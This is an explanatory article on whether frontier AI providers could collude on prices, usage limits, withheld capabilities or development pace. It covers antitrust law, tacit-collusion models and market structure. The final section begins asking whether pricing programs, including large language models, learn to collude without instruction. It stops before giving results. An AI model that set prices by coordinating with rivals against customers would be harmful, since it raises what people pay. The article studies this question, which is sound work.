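# Collusion among AI Providers: Prices, Product Quality and Withheld Capabilities

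## What would collusion among AI providers consist of?

Collusion is coordination among rival companies that limits competition between them and usually harms their customers. Price cartels are the familiar form, but rivals can also coordinate on how much they sell, how good their products are, or how soon they replace them with better ones. Collusion is a concern in AI because only a few companies sell access to the most capable models.

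*Antitrust & AI supply chains* (Stucke and Ezrachi) describes these systems as foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and customers use for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. A frontier provider is a company that develops and sells access to AI models at or near the highest capability available. In late 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. Their competitors include Meta, SpaceX's AI business and the Chinese developers MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, all of which *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) covers in its tests of subscription plans. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run them. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales,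 2026) reports that companies with rising AI bills have begun to turn to Chinese and open models.

### What the providers sell

Customers pay for access in two ways. Subscribers pay a fixed sum each month. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists Free, Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans. In August 2026, Pro cost $20 a month and Max started at $100, according to *Claude · Anthropic* by the price tracker ChangeRadar. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three ChatGPT Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. Developers and many businesses instead connect their own software to the model through an interface called an API and pay by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long.

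A provider limits how much a subscriber can use for the monthly fee, often over a window of a few hours, and decides which models each plan includes. Anthropic's range, for example, comprises the Mythos family (which includes the Fable models), Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. A price change for subscribers or for customers billed by the token need not reach the other group. In September 2026 Anthropic cut the price of cached input (text that the provider has stored from an earlier request) on Claude Fable 5.1 from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. The cut did not benefit subscribers, because Anthropic does not bill them by the token. In *Two Meters*, a developer who blogs as paddo (2026) noted complaints that the new model used up subscribers' limits faster.

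Morales reported that the use a $200 ChatGPT subscription allows could cost as much as $14,000 at token prices. Megalaa and colleagues describe subscriptions as heavily subsidised and roughly estimate that they bring in only a tenth of Anthropic's revenue. Providers use subscriptions to win customers, and many potential customers remain, since only 3% of US households paid for AI for personal use in June 2026 (Bisaha 2026, *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?*).

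The advertised price is a poor guide for anyone looking for collusion. If a provider halves the usage allowance on a $200 plan, a customer who uses the whole allowance pays twice as much per unit of work, even though the advertised price stays the same.

### What they could coordinate on

Competition law covers more than price. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) also include output, product quality, variety and innovation among the things on which companies compete. For AI providers, this means competition on price, quality of service, the release of capabilities and the pace of development.

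The simplest form of collusion would be on price. In June 2026 Google lowered the monthly price of its entry-level AI plan from $7.99 to $4.99, and OpenAI was weighing large reductions, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). Meta had just launched its first paid tiers, starting at $7.99. If the three had been colluding instead of competing, they would have had an understanding that nobody's cheapest plan should go below $7.99.

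AI providers could collude on quality degradation, which is a drop in what a customer receives at the same price, such as weaker answers, slower service or tighter usage limits. OpenAI's changes to its $200 plan in 2026 are an example of quality degradation, though not of coordination. On 10 September it stopped taking new subscribers to the plan because of demand for its GPT-6 Astra model. It reopened the plan on 30 September with about half the earlier usage allowance (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*), and argued that cheaper models and the end of a five-hour cap would make up the difference. Existing subscribers were to lose the larger allowance at the end of October, and OpenAI also had a new $500 plan (Constantin, 2026, *'A new renaissance of creativity'*). After customers protested, OpenAI instead doubled the limits on all its Pro plans on 30 October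 (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*).

For that episode to be collusion, a second company would have to take part. If OpenAI and Anthropic settled on the same reduced allowance, neither could win customers by offering more, and unhappy customers could not get a larger allowance by switching from one to the other. Megalaa and colleagues saw the reverse in 2026, when OpenAI's habit of resetting its customers' limits early helped force Anthropic to withdraw planned cuts several times. Quality deserves close attention because many AI products are free or cheap. Berin, Suzor and Cerione point out in *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* that harm to consumers may then show up as a worse product rather than a higher price.

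Providers could also coordinate on what they release. A withheld capability is something a provider's model can do that customers cannot buy, or can buy only in part. Claude Fable 5 was restricted in several ways within weeks of its launch in June 2026. The US government first restricted exports of the model on national security grounds. After it returned, Anthropic announced that ordinary subscriptions would no longer cover it and that users would have to buy credits. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) distinguished this change from the government's restriction. By 20 July, Anthropic had decided to include the model in its Max and Team Premium plans at about half the usual limits, while other users paid by credit. The company blamed the uneven rollout on unexpectedly high demand, according to *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026).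 A government imposed one of these restrictions and a single firm imposed the others, whereas collusion would be an agreement between rivals to keep their best models out of cheaper plans, or to release nothing before a set date.

AI companies could also collude on the pace of development, before there is a product to price or ration. Pacing means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities, alone or jointly. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company whose model fails a safety threshold notifies its competitors, and all of them stop work on that type of model until they have dealt with the risk. Such a pause might prevent a disaster, but it worries lawyers because the participants would not need to outdo one another while it lasted. The parties to the Buist lawsuit dispute whether AI companies made an agreement of this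 kind in 2026.

### Two providers, one price rise

Suppose that two providers, A and B, each sell a $20 plan, and that within the same fortnight both raise it to $25.

A and B may have colluded explicitly, which means that rivals limit competition through an agreement reached by communicating. For example, A's head of sales may have called B's and the two agreed on $25. Rivals can also communicate indirectly, through a common supplier such as a vendor of pricing software.

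A and B may reach the $25 price without talking. A announces the increase first. B could stay at $20 and take some of A's customers, but it expects that A would then return to $20, leaving both with their old profits. So B also raises its price to $25, and both keep it there for the same reason. This is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high or quality low without communicating, because each expects the others to retaliate if it competes harder. Customers pay the same extra $5 as they would if A and B had explicitly agreed on the price.

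Or A and B may have had the same problem. Stucke and Ezrachi note that, as of 2024, Nvidia supplied most of the processing power on which AI developers depend. If chips become more expensive and serving a subscriber costs each company $5 more, both will raise their prices, and each would have done so without the other. A shortage of computing capacity would have the same effect, and OpenAI and Anthropic both cited heavy demand when they restricted access in 2026. This is innocent parallel conduct. Parallel conduct means only that rivals act alike, for whatever reason, so the term covers A and B in every version of the story so far.

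One firm acts alone when A raises its price to $25 and B stays at $20. A may lose customers and lower its price again, or its model may be good enough to keep them. If B raises its price some months later, it is again unclear whether B is responding to its own costs or to A's increase.

A customer who sees only two companies' price lists cannot tell whether the prices changed because of an agreement made by phone, an unspoken understanding or a chip shortage. Telling these apart requires knowing why each company changed its prices and what the two communicated beforehand, and the legal outcome depends on the same facts.

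### The agreement requirement in US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". All three require some form of agreement between at least two parties. A company that raises its price, cuts its usage limits or shelves a model on its own therefore does not breach section 1. The separate law against monopolies may still apply if the company is dominant.

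Felstead uses OpenAI's charter to show how fine the line between a unilateral act and an agreement can be. In the charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-minded project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. A promise only to stop competing might count as a unilateral act. But a rival would have to accept OpenAI's help, and once the two had worked out the terms, there might well be an agreement to restrict output.

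Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing or dividing up a market, under the per se rule, without weighing their effects. They assess most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If A and B had their phone call, the per se rule would apply, and showing that $25 was a fair price would not help them. A joint pause is harder to classify. Felstead thinks a court could readily read it as an output restriction, a type of agreement that US law treats with particular suspicion, but argues that the authorities should assess good-faith safety work under the rule of reason. Even under the per se rule, a plaintiff must prove that the companies agreed.

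Proving an agreement is often the hardest part, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp* (1954) illustrates. The owner of a modern cinema about six miles from the centre of Baltimore asked the major film distributors, one by one, for newly released films. They all refused and kept such films for eight downtown cinemas, giving much the same reasons, chiefly that the suburban cinema competed with the downtown ones and could draw far fewer people. Nobody produced direct evidence of an agreement, a jury found for the distributors, and the Court let the verdict stand. It held that a jury may infer an agreement from parallel behaviour, but that such behaviour is not an offence in itself. Earlier rulings that the same distributors had conspired over film releases elsewhere did not change the result.

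The justices framed the question as whether the refusals came from "independent decision or from an agreement, tacit or express". A tacit agreement is one that nobody put into words, and section 1 covers it. Tacit collusion, as economists use the term, involves no agreement, only each firm's forecast of what the others will do. In *Brooke Group*, a case about cut-price cigarettes, the U.S. Supreme Court (1993) described it as a process, "not in itself unlawful", by which firms in a concentrated market arrive at a supracompetitive price, meaning one higher than competition would produce. The justices doubted that this happens easily, because firms that cannot talk must rely on ambiguous signals, and an attempt to punish a rival for undercutting may set off a price war. They also observed that the market is working as it should when prices rise because demand exceeds supply. An AI provider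 short of computing capacity would probably use this point to defend a price increase.

Tacit collusion can cost customers as much as a cartel, but it is hard to say what a court could order to stop it. Any seller looks at its rivals' prices before setting its own, so a judge who wanted to forbid tacit collusion would have to tell B to choose its price as if A did not exist. In a 2015 case about text-message prices, the appeals judge Richard Posner wrote that tacit collusion does not violate the Sherman Act and "probably shouldn't", a remark that the law firm Winston & Strawn cites as typical of current thinking. If A and B reach $25 without an agreement, their customers therefore have no claim under section 1.

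Plaintiffs therefore look for plus factors, meaning evidence beyond parallel conduct that makes an agreement more likely than independent choice. The most obvious are records of contact between the companies. Another is conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone. If B had spare capacity and was gaining customers at $20, its move to $25 looks strange unless it knew that A would not undercut it. Such conduct does not by itself prove an agreement, though, because a firm engaged in tacit collusion would make the same move if it only predicted that A would not undercut it.

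In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much of this a plaintiff needs at the outset. Telephone and internet subscribers sued four regional companies that, they alleged, controlled at least 90% of local telephone service in the 48 contiguous states. They pointed out that all four had obstructed new competitors and that none had moved into another's territory, and they quoted one company's chief executive as saying that competing in a neighbour's territory might bring in "a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right". The Court held that the case should be dismissed, since each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers. A complaint must contain enough facts, which the judge assumes to be true, to suggest that the companies agreed, and parallel conduct plus a bare assertion of conspiracy is not enough.

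The justices said that a plaintiff needs only enough facts to create a reasonable expectation that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over its documents, will turn up evidence of an agreement. The plaintiff need not show that an agreement is probable. The justices were concerned that discovery in antitrust cases is so expensive that defendants might settle weak claims to avoid it. The rule is still a problem for customers of A and B, because the companies hold the emails that would prove a phone call, and customers can't get them until a judge lets the case go forward. The opinion gives one example, which both sides accepted, of parallel conduct that would be suggestive enough. In it, several competitors make complex and unprecedented changes to their pricing structure at the very same time, for no other discernible reason. Two providers might meet that standard if they switched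 on the same day to the same novel formula for counting usage and neither could explain why, but they would not come close if each just added $5 to a plan.

### Concerted practices in EU law

The EU's counterpart to section 1 is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers agreements, which the European Commission defines as a "concurrence of wills" to cooperate, and decisions by trade associations. It also covers concerted practices, in which companies have not reached an agreement but knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. To prove a concerted practice, the authority must show that the companies coordinated with each other, that they then acted on the market, and that the coordination led to those actions.

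Suppose A's head of sales tells B's head of sales at a conference that A is going to $25 next month. B's head of sales says nothing, and both companies raise their prices. An American court would have to decide whether it could infer an agreement from the remark and what followed. The European Commission would have an easier task, since it need not find that B promised anything. Without any contact, though, the two systems reach much the same result. Under EU law, there is no concerted practice where there is no evidence of communication and the parallel pricing results from the normal working of a market with few sellers. *EU competition law*, an Oxford University Press chapter overview, traces this rule to the *Wood Pulp* judgment.

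Article 101 also has a rough equivalent of the per se rule. The authority does not have to examine the effects of an agreement that is harmful by nature, which lawyers call a restriction "by object". An agreement can be a restriction by object even if it has no direct link to consumer prices. Companies can still defend such an agreement by showing that its advantages offset the damage to competition.

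A government's role could affect whether AI companies are liable for jointly slowing development. Under the Commission's guidelines, Article 101 does not apply when national law requires the conduct or leaves companies no room to compete, but companies that make an anticompetitive agreement because officials urged them to regulate themselves remain liable for it.

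## Could AI providers sustain a tacit understanding?

A tacit understanding that keeps A and B at $25 lasts only if each company would lose more from the other's retaliation than it would gain by quietly dropping to $24. Economists study this as a repeated game, in which the same firms set prices month after month and can react to each other's past prices. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, is the best short guide to that theory.

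### When cheating does not pay

Suppose that n firms sell the same product, have the same costs and all charge the same supracompetitive price. Together they earn a profit of π a month, so each earns π/n. Each firm values a dollar next month at b dollars today, where b is a little below 1, and a dollar in two months at b². If everyone keeps to the price, each firm's future profits are worth

(π/n) × (1 + b + b² + …) = (π/n) / (1 − b).

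Now one firm secretly undercuts the others by a cent. Because the products are identical, every customer moves to it and it earns the whole π. Its rivals take T months to find out, and T is the detection lag. They then cut their prices to cost, and from that point nobody earns a profit. The cheater's profits are worth

π × (1 + b + … + b^(T−1)) = π × (1 − b^T) / (1 − b).

A firm keeps to the understanding if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Both contain π and 1/(1 − b), which cancel, and 1/n ≥ 1 − b^T remains. Rearranged, the condition is

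b^T ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Ivaldi and colleagues derive the right-hand side for n firms that can respond after one period, and the left-hand side for two firms that need T periods. The formula here combines the two results. The right-hand side rises with the number of firms because a firm with a quarter of the market can gain the other three quarters by cheating, while one of two equal firms can gain only half. The left-hand side falls as T grows because a longer lag gives the cheater more months of profit and delays the punishment.

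When the condition is met, firms can sustain an understanding, but they could also compete hard every month. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory is little help in predicting which outcome a particular industry will settle on.

### A visible price cut and a secret project

With four frontier providers, b^T must be at least 0.75. In this example, the weight b reflects both ordinary impatience and the chance that a better rival displaces the firm before it can earn its future profits. Impatience alone would make b 0.99 a month, which corresponds to a required return of about 13% a year. If h is the monthly chance of displacement, then b = 0.99 × (1 − h). Ivaldi and colleagues treat the risk of an outside innovator wiping out the incumbents in the same way.

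Rivals see a cut in a posted price within a month, so the understanding holds if 0.99 × (1 − h) ≥ 0.75, where h is a provider's monthly risk of going out of business. This is true for any h up to about 24%. A firm facing a 24% risk would expect to last about four months. Few real businesses are so insecure, so four identical providers could easily hold a posted price.

Now suppose that providers have an understanding to hold back some capability, and that one could break it with a secret project that the others would discover after twelve months. The twelfth root of 0.75 is about 0.976, so the provider will keep to the understanding only if 0.99 × (1 − h) is at least 0.976. This means that h, its monthly risk of losing its market, can be no more than about 1.4%, or roughly 15% a year. A provider that sees a larger risk will start the secret project.

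Unlike a secret discount, a secret project earns nothing until launch. This does not change the calculation, because before launch the cheater earns the same profit as it would have earned anyway. T is the number of months after launch during which only the cheater has the better product. If rivals learn of the project only at launch and then need twelve months to match it, T is still twelve.

The table shows the highest monthly risk of displacement at which an understanding survives. The three-month column might apply to a cut in answer quality or usage allowances, because outsiders have to measure such a cut before they can be sure of it.

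| Number of equal firms | Seen after 1 month | Seen after 3 months | Seen after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 20% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 33% | 12% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 24% | 8% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 16% | 5% | 0.5% |

Posted prices are thus much easier to police than withheld capabilities, mostly because deviations are detected sooner. Lengthening the detection lag from one month to twelve cuts the tolerable risk by a factor of ten or more in every row, while increasing the number of firms from two to six cuts it to about a third in the one-month column.

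Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models AI development. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to maximum speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both firms race if that risk is low, and the leader pauses in its own interest if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Slower development is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its internal capabilities until it deploys them, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

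Their model also shows how companies could restrain themselves without the usual threat of a price war, since the shared danger gives them some reason to hold back. People inside the industry seem to doubt that this is enough. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition for an internationally backed slowdown, and signatories at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said that no lab could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

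### Where the simple model misleads

The model assumes that a firm that undercuts its rivals wins every customer. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates short-run price elasticities just above one, using records from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. At an elasticity of one, a 10% price cut brings in about 10% more usage, so the provider's revenue barely changes while its computing costs rise. Such a provider has little reason to break an understanding to keep prices high, but it also has little need for one, because it can charge a high price on its own.

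*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for new AI models. Every major launch it tracked coincided with growth in the whole market, and Claude's user base grew when OpenAI released a model. The evidence is weak, since everyone's user numbers were rising and a launch may still have taken customers the rival would otherwise have gained. But if the finding is right, cheating brings in less than the economic model assumes, and retaliation hurts less too.

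Limited computing capacity also reduces the gain from cheating. A provider with only enough chips to double its sales would earn twice its usual profit by cheating, rather than four times, and its threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, the same as for two firms. The shortage of computing that OpenAI and Anthropic cited in 2026 would weaken the temptation to undercut. But rivals who are also short of chips cannot punish a cheater by greatly expanding their own sales. Ivaldi and colleagues find the overall effect ambiguous when all firms face the same limit, but conclude that collusion becomes harder when one firm has much more capacity than the others, because that firm has more to gain from cheating and less to fear from retaliation.

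The risk of displacement may also depend on what the firms collude on. Four providers that keep their prices high still improve their models, but if they hold back capabilities, the models they offer stop improving while outsiders advance. Withholding capabilities therefore raises h in the case where a high h makes the understanding least sustainable.

### How many providers, and how equal?

Estimates of market share depend heavily on what one counts. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts Anthropic at 55% of business spending on API access, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). An earlier survey of 100 chief information officers by the investment firm a16z put OpenAI at 56% of enterprise model spending, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.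 Timing explains part of the gap, and the choice of respondents probably explains much of the rest.

Worldwide revenue is more evenly spread. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* puts Anthropic's share at 31.4% for the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's at 29.0%, Google's at 12.1% and Microsoft's at 7.2%. The Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba each had between 3% and 5%. The ranking by monthly users is different again, with Meta at 1.2 billion in April 2026 and OpenAI and Google at about a billion each, according to Counterpoint.

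Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculates that the index for the market in running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. Counterpoint's revenue shares give about 2,075, equivalent to just under five equal firms. On Menlo's figures, however, the index for business API spending is about 4,070, equivalent to two or three equal firms, up from roughly 2,800 a year earlier. The example's four firms are a fair approximation for the world market but too many for the business segment.

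The firms are also unequal, and the smallest is the most likely to break an understanding because it gains most by cheating. For a firm with share s, the threshold is 1 − s instead of 1 − 1/n. Google has 9% of business API spending, so its threshold is 0.91. It could keep to an understanding on posted prices if its monthly risk of displacement were below about 8%. It would break one on capabilities even with no risk of displacement, because 0.99 to the twelfth power is 0.89, which is below the threshold.

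That calculation treats business API sales as Google's only market. Ivaldi and colleagues show that firms that meet in several markets can collude more easily, because a firm can punish a rival in one market for what it did in another. In their example, two firms have one market to themselves and share a second with a third firm. Collusion in the second market alone would require the firms to place a weight of at least 0.67 on the future, but 0.6 is enough when the two firms can also punish each other in the first market. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for consumers as well as businesses, so if Google cut its prices for businesses, OpenAI could respond with a cheaper consumer plan.

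If any two providers are well placed to collude, they are OpenAI and Anthropic, which have almost equal shares of world revenue. *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) studied the mergers that the European Commission examined for the risk of tacit collusion. It found that the Commission rarely saw tacit collusion, and when it did, it was mostly in markets with two firms of similar size. The Commission's judgments may not match where collusion actually occurs.

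SpaceX's AI business could undermine an understanding between Anthropic and OpenAI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that, among US businesses that pay their bills through Ramp, a corporate-card company, 44.8% paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceX. These figures don't reflect how much each business spent. SpaceX's share had risen 2.2 percentage points in a month, and Kharazian says it has an immense advantage in computing power and expects it to put more pressure on prices. Economists call a firm like this a maverick, because it has spare capacity, a small share to protect and a lot to gain.

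### Hidden discounts and false alarms

Anyone can read a provider's price list, so a lag of a month or less is realistic for posted prices. The prices large customers pay are harder to see. Kharazian finds that 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. A provider could offer a few of these customers a private discount without changing its list price. Ivaldi and colleagues add that large buyers can break up collusion by placing larger, less frequent orders, which increases the gain from undercutting and delays retaliation.

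*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses how firms can collude when demand is uncertain and they cannot see each other's prices. Ivaldi and colleagues explain the idea with two firms. Each sees only its own sales, and in some months demand collapses for reasons unrelated to either firm. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand has collapsed or its rival has cheated. If it always assumed that demand had collapsed, the rival could cheat without being punished. So both start a price war whenever sales collapse, keep it up just long enough to make cheating unprofitable, and then return to the high price. If demand collapses more than half the time, no price war is long enough and the understanding fails.

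AI providers would often face this puzzle, since a provider may lose business customers because of a secret discount, a better model from a rival or a project that ended. An understanding might then break down every few months even if nobody cheated. Price cuts therefore don't prove that firms are competing. The average price per million tokens that Ramp's customers paid fell by 21% in one month in autumn 2026, which could reflect competition, a shift to cheaper models or, in theory, a price war of the Green and Porter kind.

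### Growth, entry and switching

Growth makes future profits worth more relative to today's, which favours collusion as long as the number of firms stays the same. In the formula, it multiplies b by 1 + g, where g is the monthly growth rate. Menlo Ventures estimates that business spending on using AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year, or about 15% a month. At that rate, four firms with a twelve-month lag could tolerate a displacement risk of about 14% a month instead of 1.4%. But growth may already have slowed. Spending by Ramp's customers grew by 1.65% in October 2026, and at that rate the firms could tolerate a risk of only about 3% a month.

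The companies' finances make a tacit understanding harder to sustain. OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and enormous losses in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. A company that has to keep raising money may care more about customers now than about future margins.

Fast growth also attracts new firms, and Ivaldi and colleagues hold that collusion cannot last where entry is easy. If two incumbents expect a competitor to enter and sell at cost with probability m in any period, their threshold for sustaining collusion rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − m), because entry would eliminate their profits whether or not they had kept to the collusive price.

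Entry at the frontier has been possible but expensive. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, noted that Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and that 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 in little more than a year and a half. They also warned that economies of scale might concentrate the market later. Computing power is not yet concentrated among a few developers. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, though a newcomer would still have to pay for its share of the rest.

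Customers can also leave, which raises the reward for undercutting. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), which used Ramp's data from the summer, reported that businesses readily move between laboratories according to performance, price and rules on data. In Ramp's October figures, only 56.8% of businesses paid any AI company, so at least 28.6%, half of those that paid, must have had accounts with both Anthropic and OpenAI. For these customers, switching may take little more than sending the next request to the other account. However, Demirer and colleagues found that more firms had begun to use several models but that most concentrated their use on one.

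### How far do open-weight and Chinese models limit prices?

Open-weight models limit what frontier providers could charge, even if they colluded. No single seller controls such a model, so there is nobody to bring into an understanding. In a 2026 version of their study, Demirer and colleagues find that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*, China's DeepSeek overtook Google in July 2026 to become the second-largest laboratory by volume on Vercel, a platform for software developers.

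Open models put only a loose ceiling on the prices of closed ones. Menlo Ventures reports that open models accounted for 19% of business usage in 2026, up from 11%, but only 4% of spending. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, found that even drastic differences in cost did not fully shift demand, and that users kept choosing closed models for high-value work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes some of this to the cost of switching, but adds that a large enough price gap outweighs that cost. Its example is the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

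The pressure depends on how much a customer needs the newest models. Du estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, but finds almost no trend for flagship models. A tacit understanding on prices would be hardest to sustain for cheap models, where open alternatives are good enough, and easiest for flagship models, where only a few companies compete.

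Open models would also limit how long frontier providers could hold back a capability. On Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, performs as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If the best closed models stopped improving and open-weight developers kept their pace, open models would catch up in about that time. Open-weight developers might slow down, though, if part of their progress comes from imitating the leaders.

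### Colluding on one thing and competing on another

The analysis so far has assumed that firms make only one choice and collude on it. *Semicollusion* (Steen and Sørgard, 2009) surveys cases in which firms collude on some choices and compete on others, such as a price cartel whose members compete through advertising. AI providers can monitor each other's prices but cannot easily monitor each other's research, so they would detect cheating on price sooner. This suggests that a tacit understanding on price, combined with an all-out race for capability, would be more stable than the reverse.

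AI providers might sustain an understanding on price even while each invests to beat the others. Fershtman and Muller (1986), in *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets*, examined firms that compete in long-run investment and collude on price. Only the outcome with a stable price agreement satisfied the refinement they used to choose among the model's possible outcomes.

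Fershtman and Gandal (1994), in *Disadvantageous semicollusion*, show that firms that collude on price but compete on quality may end up worse off than if they had competed on everything. Suppose that an understanding on price doubles the profit on each subscriber from $5 to $10 a month. Each subscriber is now worth twice as much to win, so every provider spends more on training a better model. If they all improve equally, no one gains any subscribers, and the extra research may cost more than the extra $5 brings in. Customers pay more but get better models. Brod and Shivakumar (1999), in *Advantageous Semi‐Collusion*, add that when firms benefit from each other's research, such a price cartel can leave firms and consumers both better off or both worse off. AI companies learn from each other's products and publications, so the effect on customers could go either way.

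Providers could also do the reverse, holding back on capability while competing on price. The attraction would be lower research spending. Menlo Ventures estimates that every dollar spent on developing models in 2026 brought in $1.70 of revenue, so development absorbed nearly 60% of what customers paid. If all the rivals slowed down, they could save a large part of that without raising posted prices. In *R&D cooperation and product market competition*, Cabral (2000) models firms that cooperate on improving a product but compete in selling it, and looks for self-enforcing arrangements.

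Ivaldi and colleagues consider collusion on research "very unlikely", because rivals cannot monitor each other's research, the results are uncertain and the delays are long. Two features of AI weaken their argument. A shared fear of disaster gives each company its own reason to slow down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Frontier research also takes so much computing power that companies often have to rent it, sometimes from competitors.

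### Investors in more than one provider

Some rivals have a financial interest in each other's success. Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships, lists Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, Amazon's in Anthropic and OpenAI, and Nvidia's in OpenAI and xAI. Google has invested in its competitor Anthropic. In November 2025 Anthropic announced investments of up to $10 billion from Nvidia and up to $5 billion from Microsoft, so both companies back the two leading rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic.

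A stake in a competitor, or cross-holding, makes cheating less attractive because the cheater takes part of its gain from profits it already shares. If four equal providers each held 10% of the profits of each of the others, a provider that kept to an understanding would earn its own quarter of the total plus a tenth of the other three quarters, or 32.5%. The threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.675, and with a twelve-month lag the tolerable risk of displacement would rise from 1.4% to about 2.2% a month. Real holdings are less symmetrical. Google's stake in Anthropic gives Google a reason to compete less aggressively against Anthropic, but gives Anthropic no such reason in return.

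Cross-holdings also change the incentive to innovate. Shelegia and Spiegel (2024), in *Horizontal Partial Cross Ownership and Innovation*, distinguish two effects. A firm with a stake in its rival competes less hard on price, which changes what an innovation is worth, and it bears part of the harm its innovation does to the rival. Consumers may gain or lose, depending on the size and symmetry of the stakes and on the size and cost of the innovation.

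Supply contracts can weaken competition between rivals, as ownership stakes can. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy $45 billion of computing from SpaceX, which sells the rival Grok models. Jing fears that SpaceX may compete less hard against a customer that pays it so much. A company that hosts a rival's computing may also learn when the rival trains its models. This would shorten the detection lag, the main obstacle to an understanding on capabilities. Jing raises both as risks and gives no evidence that either has happened at SpaceX.

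An investor that owns parts of several competitors is a common owner. It would prefer that they not compete hard for customers, since one company's gain is another's loss. Researchers have long disputed whether managers act on that preference, mostly using evidence from US airlines. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) that tickets on the average route cost 3% to 7% more than they would have under separate ownership. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone replied in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022) that the correlation between common ownership and ticket prices came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, and not from who owned and controlled the airlines.

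The airline evidence transfers poorly to AI. The common owners of airlines are mostly large fund managers with no other business in the industry, whereas Nvidia sells chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell cloud computing, to the AI companies they invest in. These investors might welcome higher prices for AI models, but a joint slowdown in development would reduce their own sales. Their influence would more likely weaken competition on price than on capability.

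## Do pricing algorithms learn to collude?

A manager can work out that undercutting a rival will bring retaliation. Many companies now leave pricing to software. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Economists have asked whether a program could learn by trial and error that undercutting brings retaliation, without being told to collude.

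### How a program learns to set a price

Many later studies build on the experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). It used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which a program repeats actions that have earned high rewards and drops the others.

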